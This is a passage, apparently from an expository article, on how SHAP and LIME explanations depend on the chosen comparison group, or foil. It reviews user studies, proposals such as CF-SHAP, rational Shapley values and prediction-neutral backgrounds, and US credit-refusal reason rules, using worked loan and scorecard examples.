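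LIME and SHAP charts are factual explanations in this sense, since they list features of the input and how much each one contributed. So the people who liked this kind of explanation best were those who were not surprised, and most of them didn't need one. After an obvious mistake, such as a match report filed under cookery, a reader who asks why may want to know how a classifier that usually works could get this wrong. The foil is then a working classifier, and neither LIME nor SHAP can compare the classifier with a better version of itself. This reading fits the requests for mechanistic explanations, but Riveiro and Thill did not test it.

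Riveiro has suggested that people first need to learn how a system works and can use counterfactual explanations later. Her planned studies include tracking people's eye movements to predict the foil. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a related project to model what users expect and test the resulting explanations with clinicians and teachers. Such tests would fill a gap, since Riveiro, who reviewed 95 empirical studies of AI explanations with Thill, reports in *Explainable AI* that realistic experiments were lacking.

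### How data scientists read SHAP

Someone who knows which foil she wants can still misread a chart that uses a different one. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists read such charts in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They first observed 11 people at a large technology company who worked with a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used the SHAP package. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which computes its score by adding up one curve per feature, so users can look at the curves directly. All 11 received a printed tutorial on their tool.

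The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. Three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education, so that each looked less important than it was. One noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, though, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

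These figures cover both tools, but the SHAP users' comments show what confused them. One complained that the numbers on the plot had "no context for what they are". Another "didn't fully grasp what SHAP values were" but assumed that such a popular package must be showing them for a reason. This participant also thought log-odds might be easier to judge than predicted values. A third became sceptical after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer.

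Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those who used SHAP answered fewer questions about the charts correctly than those who used the GAM, felt less sure that they understood the charts, and found the task more demanding. The SHAP charts explained a different model of similar accuracy, so the survey compares two packages rather than two theories.

For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Compared with participants who saw the real charts, this group had less confidence in the model but rated the explanations as no less reasonable. Some invented reasons for the rankings they saw. One participant with a rearranged SHAP chart said it "makes actual sense" that a college education, a full-time job, a spouse and white race pointed to a high income.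 About two thirds of all participants considered the model fit for deployment.

The comments also show people reading the charts without a comparison. A participant who saw the real SHAP charts approved of the model because it "provides a bonus to individuals in working age range and penalizes others". But SHAP values depend on the background data, so the same person's age could get a value near zero if the background were people of similar age. Bonuses and penalties suggest a points system in which everyone starts at zero, whereas SHAP starts at the average prediction.

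The participant may have understood this and been writing loosely. Kaur and colleagues asked people to describe the axes of the charts, and few could describe the charts accurately, but their study was not designed to test whether people knew which cases SHAP had averaged over. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people a SHAP chart and asking which group the model's score for this person had been compared with: everyone in the data, people with similar characteristics, people with the opposite outcome, or nobody.

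### Eight comparisons on the same screen

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) changed the comparison without telling participants. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, which covered income, card fraud, two kinds of lending, and health risks in pregnancy. For each case, participants decided whether there was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

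The screen showed the model's score, where it ranked among all the scores, and a bar chart of the four largest attributions. Short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high" described the chart. Participants could also look up the case's values and how common they were. The layout was always the same, but the attributions came from one of eight versions of SHAP, which differed in how they filled in absent features. For comparison, some cases had no explanation.

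The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds of a correct decision, or of greater confidence, than with no explanation. For clarity, it means people were more likely to call the explanation clear than they were on average.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The mean of the column | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
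| A random value from the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from the same real row (marginal filling) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately from each column | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that fit the features kept (conditional filling) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case that reaches a target score | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from rows with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

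None of the versions reliably changed people's accuracy, but conditional filling, the altered case and the column mean clearly raised their confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's advice. But the figures don't show that people accepted more of the model's mistakes.

Participants found explanations clearest when the method, like QII, drew each absent value separately from its own column, which produces many unrealistic composites. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand an explanation that stays true to the model. But participants saw only the bars and sentences, not the composites, so they cannot have judged whether the composites were realistic. This version may have been clearer partly because the screen showed how the score and each value compared with the whole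 dataset, which suits attributions that also compare each value with its column. Zeros and random values from a feature's range have no such connection to the data, and participants found both confusing.

The method in the last row of the table comes closest to using a foil in the usual sense, because it compares the case with others whose scores lie in a chosen range. Of the eight versions, this one produced the attributions that changed most between a case and an altered copy on the other side of the decision threshold, and that were concentrated on the fewest features. Philosophers and psychologists would expect people to like both properties, yet people found this version confusing. This may have been because they weren't told about the chosen range. If they assumed that the chart compared the case with everyone, the bars would have seemed the wrong size. The result is therefore evidence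 against unlabelled contrasts, but not much evidence about contrasts that people ask for or can see.

Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. To get explanations quickly, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the Shapley values. Its top feature agreed with a slower reference calculation 90% of the time for the version in the last row and 80% for marginal filling, but only 63% for conditional filling and 53% for the altered case. The charts were therefore least accurate for the two versions with the largest effects on confidence.

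### The average prediction as a foil

The studies of why-questions are about outcome foils, so they bear most directly on SHAP's average prediction. This average is most likely to match the foil people have in mind when they know the population well but don't yet know the case. A fraud analyst who opens a flagged payment has usually seen many ordinary ones. In the fraud data that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used, about one payment in eleven was fraudulent, even after they had removed many of the legitimate ones. If a SHAP background has a similar mix and the model is reasonably accurate, most of the reference payments are ordinary and have low scores. Asking why this score is so far above average is then nearly the same as asking why the model flagged this payment when it passes most payments.

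The match gets worse once the person knows the details. In an invented example, a lender approves every application that scores at least 0.50, and the average score is 0.30. It refuses an applicant who scores 0.35. Her SHAP values for approval sum to +0.05, because she scored above average. If she asks "Why did you refuse me?", the chart shows, on balance, reasons for approving her. If approved applicants score 0.70 on average and the background contains only them, her values sum to −0.35. She had probably expected approval, so the negative total fits her question, but by default she would get the positive one.

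An average over everyone resembles the prior expectation of someone who has not yet read the file. In Besch and Gerstenberg's study, prior expectation predicted the foil less well than what people who knew the outcome thought could have happened. Norm theory also suggests that the refused applicant would think of similar cases, such as a colleague on the same salary who got a loan, rather than a cross-section of all applicants. Neither the theory nor the experiment is about numerical predictions, so applying them to a classifier's scores is an inference. But they give no reason to expect that people who ask about a particular case will usually have the average in mind.

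### "Any other bin" and a deleted word as foils

LIME's bins and deletions are alternatives to a feature of the input, not to the prediction. Besch and Gerstenberg did not ask people about such alternatives. The alternative people would choose presumably depends on the outcome they expected. An applicant who expected approval but was refused will probably think of changes that could have led to approval.

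For income, that means a higher income. LIME's "any other bin" fits her question best if she is in the lowest bin, because every other bin is then higher. In the earlier loan example, the coefficient for that bin was −0.47, and its sign correctly shows that her low income counted against her. Its size may still mislead her if she is thinking of a modest pay rise. Moving up one bin would raise the average score by only 0.20, less than half the size of the coefficient, while moving to the top bin would raise it by 0.80.

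In the middle bins, even the sign can be wrong for her question, as it was for the applicant in the third bin. A feature with only two categories, such as employed or not employed, avoids this problem because there is only one other category. With 20 occupations, "any other category" is a mixture, so a nurse who wonders how a doctor would have fared gets a comparison that also includes labourers and pilots.

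Even when a feature has only two categories, LIME's random rows also change most of the applicant's other features. Each alternative in the window scenario changed the person, the action or whether anyone acted, and kept most of the situation the same. The researchers wrote those alternatives, so they don't prove that people think this way. But an applicant who asks about her income is probably not imagining someone who differs from her in most other ways.

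Deleting a word is a natural comparison if the text still makes sense without it. A reader who skims "not good" may notice only "good" and be surprised by the negative label. In that case, the alternative she has in mind is the text without "not". Deleting "good" leaves only "not", which no reviewer would write, so someone who asks why "good" matters is more likely to be thinking of another word in its place, such as "bad" or "great". One LIME chart can therefore include both a comparison the reader wants and one that is meaningless to her.

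Deletion also fails when the reader already knows which word caused the problem. Suppose a classifier files the headline "Apple cuts prices" under food, and the reader expected technology. Without "Apple", the headline could be about almost anything, so the score for food probably drops, and LIME gives "Apple" most of the weight. The reader already knew that, and wants to know why the classifier treated the word as the fruit rather than the company. No deletion can separate the two readings, because both contain the same word, although changing the surrounding words might. If many text classifier mistakes are like this, that could be one reason some of Riveiro and Thill's participants asked how the system worked instead of which words it had used.

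## Choosing the comparison to fit the question

A user of SHAP who knows which foil she has in mind can often find background rows to represent it. For a refused loan applicant, researchers have proposed several backgrounds:

| Background | What someone must supply | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted applicants | The approval threshold | Why did the model refuse her when it accepted others? |
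| Accepted applicants who share features she picks | The threshold, the features to hold fixed, her preferences | Why did it refuse her, given what she takes as settled? |
| The most similar applicants with the opposite decision | The threshold, a measure of similarity | Why did it refuse her when it accepted people like her? |
| One constructed input exactly at the threshold | The threshold | Why did her score fall on this side of it? |
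| Real applicants close to the threshold | The threshold | The same, but compared with real people |
| Real applicants with nearly average scores | Nothing beyond the model and its data | Why does her score differ from the average? |

### Accepted applicants as the background

Merrick and Taly call their procedure "formulate, approximate, explain". In the "formulate" step, the person asking states a contrastive question that names the references, such as the accepted applications. The other two steps compute the attributions against those references and summarise the results. Merrick and Taly want that person to choose the references because they are otherwise a technical detail of the software.

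Their loan case uses records from Lending Club, an online lender. A five-feature model predicts the risk that a borrower will default, and they assumed a threshold at which the lender accepts 15% of applications. They asked why the model gave one high-income borrower a risk of 0.28, too high for a loan. A positive attribution counts towards refusal.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
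|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the background | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

When the borrower is compared with all applicants, the last three features seem to have nothing to do with the refusal. Accepted applicants have a lower average risk, so comparing the borrower with them leaves 0.09 more to explain, and 0.07 of that goes to these three features. The 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error does not explain the change. Even the borrower's high income counts slightly towards refusal in this comparison, presumably because the few applicants the lender accepts tend to earn more.

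The main reason is the same in both columns, so the default background would have misled only someone who wanted the full list of reasons. The accepted applicants also include many who were far safer than approval required, and a borrower who narrowly missed a loan may not want to be compared with them.

### Fixing what the user takes for granted

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) lets the user narrow the background further by choosing a contrasting outcome, which features to hold fixed and how the others may vary. Watson calls the cases that meet all three conditions the relevant subspace. In his experiments, they are real cases from the data.

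She can propose several such groups. The procedure computes Shapley values for each and keeps the ones that would help her most in deciding what to do. This requires her to write down how much she values each result of each action and how likely she thinks each result is. Watson accepts that few people could do this, and says an informal ranking of the explanations is enough.

One example is an applicant in a German credit dataset, whom Watson calls Ruth. The model gave her a probability of 0.73, just below the threshold of 0.74 but above the average of 0.70. Her ordinary SHAP values would therefore explain why she did slightly better than average, rather than why she missed the threshold. The same problem affected all 189 applicants between 0.70 and the threshold, who had the most reason to ask what had gone wrong.

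Watson instead compared Ruth with successful applicants who shared her demographic characteristics. In log-odds, her attributions were:

| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Gender, marital status | 0 |
| Age | −0.168 |
| Length of the loan | −0.115 |
| Savings | +0.013 |
| Amount of the loan | +0.061 |
| Job | +0.128 |

The attributions now sum to a negative number, as they should for a refusal. The applicant's loan was about twice as long as the comparison group's average, which Watson takes to mean that she should ask for a shorter one. The amount she asked for was also above average, but it counted in her favour, which she could not have guessed from looking through the successful applications. Her age counted against her most, even though it was one of the characteristics she was supposed to share with the group, so the match on age cannot have been exact.

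In another example, two patients with identical medical records get different explanations. A linear model predicts that both will have severe diabetes a year later. Bert will not give up bread and pasta, and Ernie will not give up meat, so each is compared with a different group. The attributions for body mass index and blood pressure are 94.9 and 29.2 with Bert's group, and 42.6 and 66.9 with Ernie's. Watson considers this difference an advantage because each patient receives reasons that suit a diet he could keep to. But a doctor who saw the two charts without their comparison groups would wrongly conclude that the model had treated the patients differently.

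Watson also used the method to look for racial bias in COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its makers have not released the program, so he trained a random forest to imitate it. He compared the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94% of them African American, with 356 defendants whose risk scores were in the lower half. Everyone in both groups was at most 33 years old and had at least one earlier offence. Under marginal filling, the gap between the attributions of race for Black and white defendants was significantly larger with the lower-risk group as the background than with the whole dataset.

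In an additive model, the gap would be the same for every background, because subtracting one attribution from the other cancels the background's average. The larger gap suggests that race interacts with other features in the forest, and that it matters more among young people with a record. An average over all defendants would partly hide this stronger effect.

### Similar people who got the other decision

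Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, choose a different background for each applicant. They point out that even if the background contains only accepted applicants, most of them may be very different from the person asking. A customer with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have banked there for decades. Their method, CF-SHAP, works as follows:

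1. Convert each feature to its percentile in the training data, so that distances in income and in age are comparable.
2. Find the 100 training cases closest to the applicant that the model decided the other way.
3. Compute SHAP values with these cases as the background, using marginal filling.
4. Give each feature a direction: "up" if its average among the 100 cases is higher than the applicant's value, and "down" if it is lower.

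Step 4 is needed because an attribution does not show which way to change a feature. Albini and colleagues illustrate this with two rejected applicants whose attributions are nearly the same, although one has to raise a feature to be accepted and the other has to lower it. The direction found in step 4 can still mislead. If half of the similar accepted applicants have higher values than the rejected applicant and half have lower ones, their average may be close to the rejected applicant's value, and small differences then determine the direction.

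Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on home-equity credit, Lending Club loans and wine quality, with up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. In the test, a hypothetical user changes only the few features that count most against her, in the directions given, until the model's decision changes. An explanation is better if she has to move those features by fewer percentiles. They compared their background with three fixed ones: the whole training set, the cases with the opposite label and the cases with the opposite prediction. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP led to the smaller change more often than the larger one. Its advantage tended to grow when the user could change more features.

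The comparison was not quite even. Ordinary SHAP doesn't show which way to change a feature, so for the fixed backgrounds the researchers chose the direction from each feature's overall correlation with the outcome. Some of the gain may therefore come from better directions rather than better attributions. The test also measures what CF-SHAP was designed to do, and its users were simulated.

### The same average, a different comparison

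Another approach first chooses the score to compare against. According to Hentschel, a 2021 method by Izzo and colleagues constructs a single input that lies exactly on the decision boundary, so the attributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the threshold. The method assumes that each feature always pushes the score in one direction, and it finds the input by adjusting a single number until the score reaches the boundary. Adjusting one number is enough for a single score, but with ten classes, nine conditions would have to hold at once, and there is no obvious way to extend the search.

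A constructed reference input may not resemble any real case. Hentschel shows the problem with a model whose score is (x(1) − 1)² + x(2), where both features follow a standard normal distribution. Using the method of Izzo and colleagues, he built a single reference with the model's average score, 2. Its value of x(2) was about 1.62, which only one input in twenty exceeds, so nearly every input got a negative attribution for x(2). The method assumes that each feature pushes the score in one direction only, and x(1) does not do so here, but an unusual reference would cause the same problem in a model that met the assumption.

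Hentschel's own proposal, the prediction-neutral background, consists of real cases whose scores are close to the average:

1. Compute the model's score for every case in the data, and the average of these scores.
2. Take a fixed number of cases, such as 100, with scores nearest to the average.
3. Shift this window of scores slightly up or down until the average within it matches the overall average as closely as possible.
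4. Pass these cases to SHAP as the background.

The new background has the same average as the full dataset by definition, but that average fixes only v(∅), the value with every feature absent. Once a coalition S contains some of the explained input's features, v(S) depends on which values the background supplies for the others, and two backgrounds with the same average can supply very different ones. The full dataset mixes cases that score far above 2 with cases that score far below it, while each case in the neutral background scores about 2.

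The difference is easy to calculate for the input x(1) = 0, x(2) = 1, which also scores 2. The model is additive, so each attribution is the feature's term in the score minus that term's average over the background. The second row uses averages implied by Hentschel's results.

| Background | Average score | Attribution of x(1) | Attribution of x(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 2 | −1 | +1 |
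| Cases that score about 2 | 2 | −0.44 | +0.44 |

Both rows sum to zero, as they must for an input with an average score. But an input with both features at their means scores only 1, and the cases that reach 2 often do so because x(2) is high. Their x(2) averages about 0.56, so a value of 1 is less unusual among them than in the whole dataset.

Hentschel also tried the method on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. He measured how far each background's average class scores were from those of the whole dataset, adjusting for how much the scores vary. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the average image, 0.27 for 100 random images and 0.16 for the neutral background. Redrawing the random images changed the attributions by about 10% of their typical size and replaced about one in twelve of the top ten pixels. The neutral background involves no random draw, so repeating the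 calculation gives the same result.

But the method needs cases with average scores, and a confident classifier may produce few of them. The hiring model gives every applicant either 0 or 1, so none is near its average of 0.5. Hentschel's remedy for sparse data is to widen the window and report how far the window's average is from the target. For the hiring model, the window would contain no applicants until it was wide enough to include all of them.

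The same procedure works with other target scores. For "why approved rather than refused?", Hentschel recommends cases close to the decision threshold. For "why wolf rather than husky?", the background would be photographs to which the classifier gives equal scores for "wolf" and "husky" and lower scores for every other class. The "wolf" and "husky" logits are nearly equal on these photographs, so the attributions for the difference between them add up to roughly the whole difference on the explained photograph. Each pair of classes then needs its own background.

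None of this makes the composites realistic, because SHAP still combines the explained case with each reference.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders face this choice. Albini and colleagues note that US credit rules require lenders to give the key factors behind an automated refusal. The applicant usually sees a short list of reasons without numbers, so a change in the ranking of factors can change the whole explanation.

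The rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. For credit-scoring systems, the official commentary has not prescribed a single way to select them, but it has named two acceptable comparison groups. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who were at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also use another method if the results are substantially similar. (The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revises the regulation and its commentary from time to time, so a lender should check the current wording.)

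For a scorecard that adds up points, SHAP with marginal filling computes this subtraction, using the chosen group as the background. In an invented example, the passing score is 200 and an applicant scores 175.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Gap from all applicants | Gap from those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 70 | 91 | 74 | −21 | −4 |
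| Existing debts | 40 | 42 | 56 | −2 | −16 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 41 | 45 | −6 | −10 |
| Savings | 30 | 28 | 27 | +2 | +3 |
| Total | 175 | 202 | 202 | −27 | −27 |

If the lender gives two reasons, comparing her with all applicants produces "payment record" and "length of credit history", while comparing her with those who just passed replaces "payment record" with "existing debts". This is because people who only just pass in this example tend to have a flawed payment record like hers and make up for it with low debts. The two groups have the same average total, so this is Hentschel's point again, and here it affects which reasons the applicant reads in the letter.

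Both letters would be accurate. The comparison with applicants who just passed better answers "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", because they were approved by the smallest margin. The comparison with all applicants explains why her score is below average.

The backgrounds researchers have proposed do not quite match either of the commentary's groups. Merrick and Taly's accepted applicants include people far above the passing score. Albini and colleagues choose applicants similar to the one refused, who need not have narrowly passed. Their background therefore changes with each refusal, whereas the commentary's groups are the same for everyone. Hentschel's boundary cases come closest, but they lie on both sides of the threshold. A lender that wanted to use one of these backgrounds would have to check how often it produced the same reasons as a method the commentary names.

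### Whether a matched foil helps people

Watson, Hentschel, and Albini and colleagues tested their backgrounds on data, not on people. The best evidence about people comes from work on other kinds of explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues used a model to predict the user's answer and made that prediction the foil.

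The 628 participants chose from seven exercises to recommend to fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants more muscle and flexibility. The AI suggests pilates, but a second model, trained on other people's unaided answers, predicts that many would choose resistance training. The explanation includes this prediction and the possibility that resistance training builds more muscle, then gives the advantage of pilates for flexibility. It leaves out what the two exercises have in common. A one-sided explanation lists every reason to choose pilates without mentioning an alternative.

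Each participant first did five tasks alone, then 14 with one kind of support, then another five alone. The table shows the share of correct answers on the last five, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Support during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer, given first | 43% |
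| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. This does not show that the match was responsible, because the contrastive explanations were also shorter and always presented two options. Comparing the predicted foil with a random one tests the match better, since both explanations had the same form. The predicted foil did six points better, but the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a random exercise was still a fairly sensible choice in this task, and that a random medical treatment would be a much worse foil.

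The participant's own answer worked no better as a foil than the predicted one, although it should have been the perfect foil. People who had to answer first also felt less competent, and felt they had less choice, than those who saw a contrast before deciding. Being told after each decision why the AI's answer was better may have felt like criticism. When their answer agreed with the AI's, they got a one-sided explanation, which may also have reduced the benefit.

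Matched foils did not improve the decisions people made with the AI's help. Accuracy was 56% with the predicted foil and 58% with one-sided explanations. When the AI was wrong, people in both groups followed it 58% of the time. But the foil had little chance to help in those cases, because it was always a worse choice than the AI's suggestion. The experiment also measured learning only minutes after the support ended, on one task and with paid online participants.

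*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent has a tree of goals and sub-goals, and a full explanation lists all the beliefs, goals and preferences that led to an action. A contrastive explanation leaves out those that would also have led to the foil, much as foil trees discard shared tests. For example, if an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen, the full answer to "why?" has six parts, including that Ann, who has a coffee machine, is not in her office. The answer to "why not a colleague's card?" has only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

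Winikoff showed people three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Those who were given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more, with median ratings of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for full explanations.

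Trust without an explanation lay in between and did not differ significantly from either. In two scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got a full one. So contrastive explanations may have done better partly because they harmed trust less than full ones did. Higher trust is also good only when the system deserves it, and Winikoff assumes these systems did.

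A mismatched foil may explain one of the results. In a scenario where a robot turned a pancake, people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. The contrastive explanation addressed why the robot had used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which is true for both methods. Someone who wondered why the robot turned the pancake at that moment would have found the answer only in the full explanation. Winikoff did not ask participants which foil they had in mind, but warns that the foil must match what the user expected and suggests letting users name it.

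SHAP can also give an attribution of zero to the very feature the reader is asking about, if the background holds that feature fixed. A long, unfocused explanation at least gives her a chance of finding what she wanted.

### Unknown, convenient and unreachable foils

Often nobody knows the user's foil. Predicting it from other people's answers worked in the exercise task, but those answers varied widely between people, and Buçinca and colleagues think a model of each individual would do better. Winikoff's program is more cautious. When a question has no stated foil, the program works out all the possible foils and keeps every reason relevant to at least one of them. This avoids the pancake problem but makes the explanation longer. The closest equivalent for SHAP would be to show attributions against two or three labelled groups side by side, as in the scorecard table.

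People can also abuse the freedom to choose a foil. Suppose the removals company from the hiring example faces a complaint that its model, which recommends only men who are good lifters, discriminates against women. If the company explains the recommended man's score using only male applicants as the background, "good lifter" gets 0.44 and "male" gets zero. The calculation is correct, but "male" would get zero whatever the model did, because everyone in the background is also male. Ruth's gender got zero for the same reason. Holding a feature fixed is reasonable when the person asking for the explanation takes it as settled, but misleading when the accused party decides that for her.

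Watson discusses the related objection that users could search for a comparison group that confirms what they already believe. He replies that the group they want may be empty, that explanations based on a handful of cases will be unstable, and that everyone has to state which group they used. The first two replies do little to constrain a company with thousands of records, because it can find many well-populated groups. Disclosure helps more, provided the company also fixes its rule for choosing groups in advance. Otherwise, a lender could compare one refused applicant with all applicants and the next with those who narrowly passed, choosing whichever comparison gave more convenient reasons.

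Attributions are not advice, even when the foil is well chosen. A shorter loan might not take Ruth past 0.74, and it would raise her monthly payments, which she may not be able to afford.

The scorecard is a simpler case because its points add up without interactions. Compared with those who just passed, the applicant loses the most points on her debts. If she reduced them to that group's level, she would gain 16 points and reach 191, which is still a refusal. Matching the group on credit history as well would bring her to 201, but she can lengthen her history only by waiting. She might do better to save more, if the scorecard offers another 25 points for savings. Neither letter would mention this option, because her savings are already above both averages.
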